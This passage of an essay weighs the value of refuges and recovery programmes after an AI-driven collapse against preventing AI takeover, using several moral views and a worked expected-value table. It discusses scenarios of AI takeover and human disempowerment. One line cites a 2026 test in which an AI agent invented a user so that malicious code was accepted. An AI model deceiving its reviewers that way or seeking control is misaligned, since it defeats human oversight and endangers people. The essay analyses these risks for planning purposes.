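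A refuge reduces the harm from an AI catastrophe without helping AI become more powerful, so the third premise doesn't apply. In the climbing analogy, a refuge is closer to a mattress at the bottom of the cliff than to chalk, which helps the climber get higher. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures to limit damage, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI is about to release, unless those measures encourage faster development of powerful AI. Their argument would therefore apply to a refuge that made AI developers bolder.

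If food stores and backup power made leaders more willing to shut down a dangerous AI early, the argument would apply in the opposite direction, because they would stop the AI before it could do as much harm.

Recovery measures also raise the difficulty that people who rebuild could lose control of a much more powerful AI than the one that caused the collapse. But without recovery there may be no people left, so a second catastrophe would be worse than doing nothing only if its result were worse than extinction. Cappelen and colleagues mention that an AI could enslave and torture people forever. Someone who thinks such an outcome is likely, or who gives it overwhelming weight, has a reason to oppose recovery. For anyone else, a second attempt that might succeed is better than none.

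### Survivors under a ruling AI

After an AI completes a takeover, people might survive only because it tolerates them, and might never rebuild an independent civilization. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, because almost all of the future's potential value depends on what happens to resources that people would no longer control.

The value of these survivors' future consists of their lives and whatever their descendants experience, so the V of a recovered civilization doesn't apply to them. If the AI treats them well, that value is positive, and a billion happy people matter even if they have no political power. But Earth would be a very small part of a civilization that spread to other stars. For someone who wants to fill the universe with good lives, most of the value would depend on what the AI did elsewhere.

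Carl Shulman, commenting on the GiveWell post, thinks AI catastrophes are more likely to end the human species than to end technological civilization, because the AI could carry on without people. The long-term loss would then come from an AI civilization being less valuable than the one humans might have created, or from that civilization eventually failing.

A refuge adds little to survival of this kind, and under a cruel AI, keeping people alive could prolong their suffering.

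### How moral views change the answer

**Total utilitarianism** adds up the wellbeing in every life, no matter when it is lived. Creating a happy person is good in the same way as making an existing person happy. Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. At 10 billion lives a century, that would be 10^17 lives on Earth alone, over 12 million times today's population. On this view, V matters far more than the lives a refuge saves directly, provided future lives are good on the whole.

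That number depends on the danger eventually ending. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction every century, it could expect to last about 100 centuries, with a trillion lives over that time. With a 20% risk, it could expect five centuries and 50 billion lives, only about six times today's population. A total utilitarian who thinks the world will always be very dangerous should therefore value recovery much less than one who expects it to become safe.

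**Person-affecting views** hold that an outcome is good or bad because it is good or bad for particular people. On many of these views, creating happy people has little or no value in itself, so humanity's survival loses most of its long-term value. The people alive today still count in full. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, the number of people alive when it was written.

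A person-affecting view favours protecting large populations. A refuge for 150 people could be extremely important to a total utilitarian if it saved the species, but on a person-affecting view it mainly saves 150 lives. Survival under a ruling AI is also much more valuable on this view than in MacAskill's scheme, because losing control of distant galaxies does no direct harm to someone who lives out a happy life.

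**Suffering-focused views** give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. Gloor argues from this perspective that recovery may be bad because it could let humanity's descendants spread suffering through space. They might create enormous numbers of suffering minds, perhaps in simulations or as software workers. Gloor thinks a civilization rebuilt after a catastrophe would more likely than not be worse than the present one, though he isn't very confident. On these views, he would consider a measure that only made rebuilding more likely to be harmful.

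Gloor says people with suffering-focused views should not increase the risk of extinction, and should look for projects that others can also support. He also notes that recovery measures have several effects in practice. For example, alternative foods might speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, and starting from a higher level could leave the new civilization safer.

Tomasik declines to support disaster shelters. He thinks preventing catastrophes could reduce suffering by avoiding wars and AI races, whereas a shelter does not prevent the disorder and helps humans "stick around to potentially cause cosmic harm". He might make an exception for measures that also keep society stable after smaller disasters.

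Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue instead that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. They compare what future people will want with what present people would want after careful reflection. The two might agree, be unrelated, or be exact opposites. The last seems by far the least likely, because many people want others to be happy and few want suffering for its own sake. They therefore expect future civilizations to put far more effort into creating good lives than bad ones.

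The weakness of this argument is that people can cause enormous suffering without wanting to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of factory farming, which exists because people want meat, not because they want to hurt animals. A harsh post-collapse society might be especially indifferent to minds it found useful.

They also argue that efforts to prevent extinction often prevent smaller catastrophes and promote cooperation, which should appeal even to people who care mostly about suffering. They roughly estimate that preventing those smaller catastrophes has half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. This is a good argument for preventing pandemics and wars, but not for building refuges, because a refuge helps only after prevention has failed. Gloor's case against recovery measures is therefore stronger than his case against reducing extinction risk in general.

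People who give suffering only somewhat more weight than happiness could still welcome recovery. MacAskill's draft estimate is that bad things should get 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones. At a weight of 10, a future where 1% of people suffer as intensely as the other 99% are happy is clearly good, but if 10% suffer, it is slightly bad. For people who hold this view, the value of recovery depends on what share of the new civilization would suffer.

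Someone unsure which view is right might want to keep humanity alive so that wiser people can decide later. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this "option value" is fairly small. In their model, if the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, the option adds 0.07. They argue, as does *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, that people who are creating terrible futures are unlikely to stop after careful moral reflection. After a collapse, the option has value only if the people who recover are willing and able to use it.

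### What else might fill the future

If humans died out instead of recovering, another species might eventually develop technology. Tomasik guesses there is about a 10% chance one would then settle space. Humans evolved roughly 400 million years after insects appeared, and Earth may have more than twice that long left. Many animals would probably survive a pandemic that killed only humans, so another technological species might take less time to evolve.

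Let p be the chance that another civilization replaces humanity and A the value of its future. The advantage of human recovery is then:

V − p × A

If V is 0.5, p is 10% and A is 0.3, the advantage falls only from 0.5 to 0.47. Someone who thinks V is −0.2 and p is 10% would find human recovery desirable only if A were below −2, which would make the other species much worse than humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that pessimists about humanity should fear its replacements even more. Their argument makes extinction less attractive to pessimists, but at Tomasik's odds it seldom changes the conclusion.

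AI successors are a more important alternative after a takeover. A misaligned AI would probably settle space whether or not a few people survived in a bunker, so the bunker wouldn't prevent the suffering or happiness the AI created, whereas preventing the takeover could. Gloor therefore considers work on giving AIs the right goals probably good on suffering-focused views, even though he is doubtful about other ways of preventing extinction. He warns that this work has its own risks, because an AI that nearly shares human values could create more suffering than one with unrelated goals.

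An AI civilization might also be good. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that AIs could build a nearly ideal future if they arrived at the right moral views and acted on them. If this is likely, an AI takeover would cause less long-term loss, though billions of people might still die.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a lesser AI-driven collapse, and a 5% chance that humanity never recovers from it. A programme of recovery measures removes a fifth of those failures. The chance that the programme makes the difference is:

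0.04 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

The programme's long-term value is 0.0004 × V. Suppose the same money could instead reduce the chance of a completed AI takeover by 0.0004. The value of that reduction would be 0.0004 × (H − U), where H is the value of the future if people stay in control and U is its value if the AI takes over.

| Case | V | Recovery programme | H and U | Cutting takeover risk |
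|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recovered civilization does as well as one that never collapsed and kept control of AI | 1 | 0.0004 | 1 and 0 | 0.0004 |
| It has a 50% chance of losing control of AI later | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 1 and 0 | 0.0004 |
| The good and harm it does cancel out | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.0004 |
| A suffering-focused view expects people to do harm and an AI to do more | −0.2 | −0.00008 | −0.2 and −0.5 | 0.00012 |

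The recovery programme is worth as much as the reduction in takeover risk only in the first row. In the last row their values have opposite signs, so a person could consistently support preventing a takeover and oppose helping people rebuild. The comparison somewhat favours prevention, because a world that only just avoids a takeover may be badly run, which would put H below 1. Reducing the two risks by the same amount might also cost very different sums.

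The table leaves out the people each measure saves directly. If half of humanity dies in a takeover, as Greenblatt expects on average, a 0.0004 reduction in risk saves about 1.6 million of 8 billion people in expectation. The recovery programme would save as many if it kept one more person in 200 alive during the collapse, since a 4% chance of saving 40 million people also saves 1.6 million in expectation. Broad food relief might achieve that. A refuge for 150 people would save six in expectation, so there is almost no person-affecting case for spending $2 billion on one.

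### Measures that also improve the recovered civilization

In this example, survivors recover from 95% of collapses without any help. The programme makes the difference in only 1% of collapses. A measure that improved what people built afterwards would have an effect in nearly all of the others too. The change in value after a collapse is roughly:

ΔR × V + R × ΔV

The first part is the gain from making recovery more likely, and the second is the gain from making the recovered civilization better. If V is 0.5, the programme's gain is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. Raising V from 0.5 to just over 0.505 would add as much. Nobody has shown that any measure can raise V by even that much, but the comparison suggests that recovery plans should cover government and values as well as seeds and tools.

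**Records of AI failures.** Survivors could learn from accounts of what AI systems had done, how people had found out, and which safeguards had failed. One entry might describe the 2026 test in which an AI agent invented a user to get malicious code accepted. Research on testing AI models and giving them the right goals would also help, because survivors would otherwise have to repeat it. The records should leave out model files and instructions for building powerful systems, so that they don't help someone win a race to build them. Keeping printed copies in many places would make it harder for a new ruler to falsify the history.

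A record made during the disaster may be the most valuable, because survivors could use it to learn who or what caused the collapse. A lesson about AI will do little good if many survivors think their neighbours attacked them. Governments could agree in advance on how to collect evidence and share it with one another.

**Records of constitutional government.** A constitution can explain how to choose leaders, limit their power and remove them peacefully. Accounts of why constitutions failed may be even more useful. Germany's 1919 constitution gave the president broad emergency powers, and governments used them heavily before Hitler took power in 1933. West Germany's drafters learned from this when they wrote the 1949 constitution, which gave the president a much weaker role, let parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, and prohibited amendments that would abolish democracy.

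That is encouraging evidence that people can build better institutions after a catastrophe. But the drafters had lived under the earlier constitution, and the occupying Western powers wanted a democracy. Survivors centuries later would have only the documents, so practice would help more than an archive alone. Towns could rehearse elections and court hearings without electricity, and countries could pass emergency laws that expire unless a parliament renews them.

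A bunker that shelters only leaders and soldiers could give them control of whatever remains. Jebari's proposal to draft residents like jurors would spread that advantage more fairly. Several refuges in different countries would also be less likely to pass on a single ideology than one large refuge run by one government or sect. This fits what MacAskill calls "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards a very good future without first knowing what that future looks like. He thinks viatopia would probably include low existential risk, many moral viewpoints and careful collective decisions.

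**Food and working local government.** Hungry people are more likely to fight and to accept a dictator. Food plans that keep towns, schools and courts going could improve V as well as save lives, and they come close to the exception Tomasik allows. They would have to feed people across borders and political divisions, because a stockpile that feeds only one side could help that side conquer the other.
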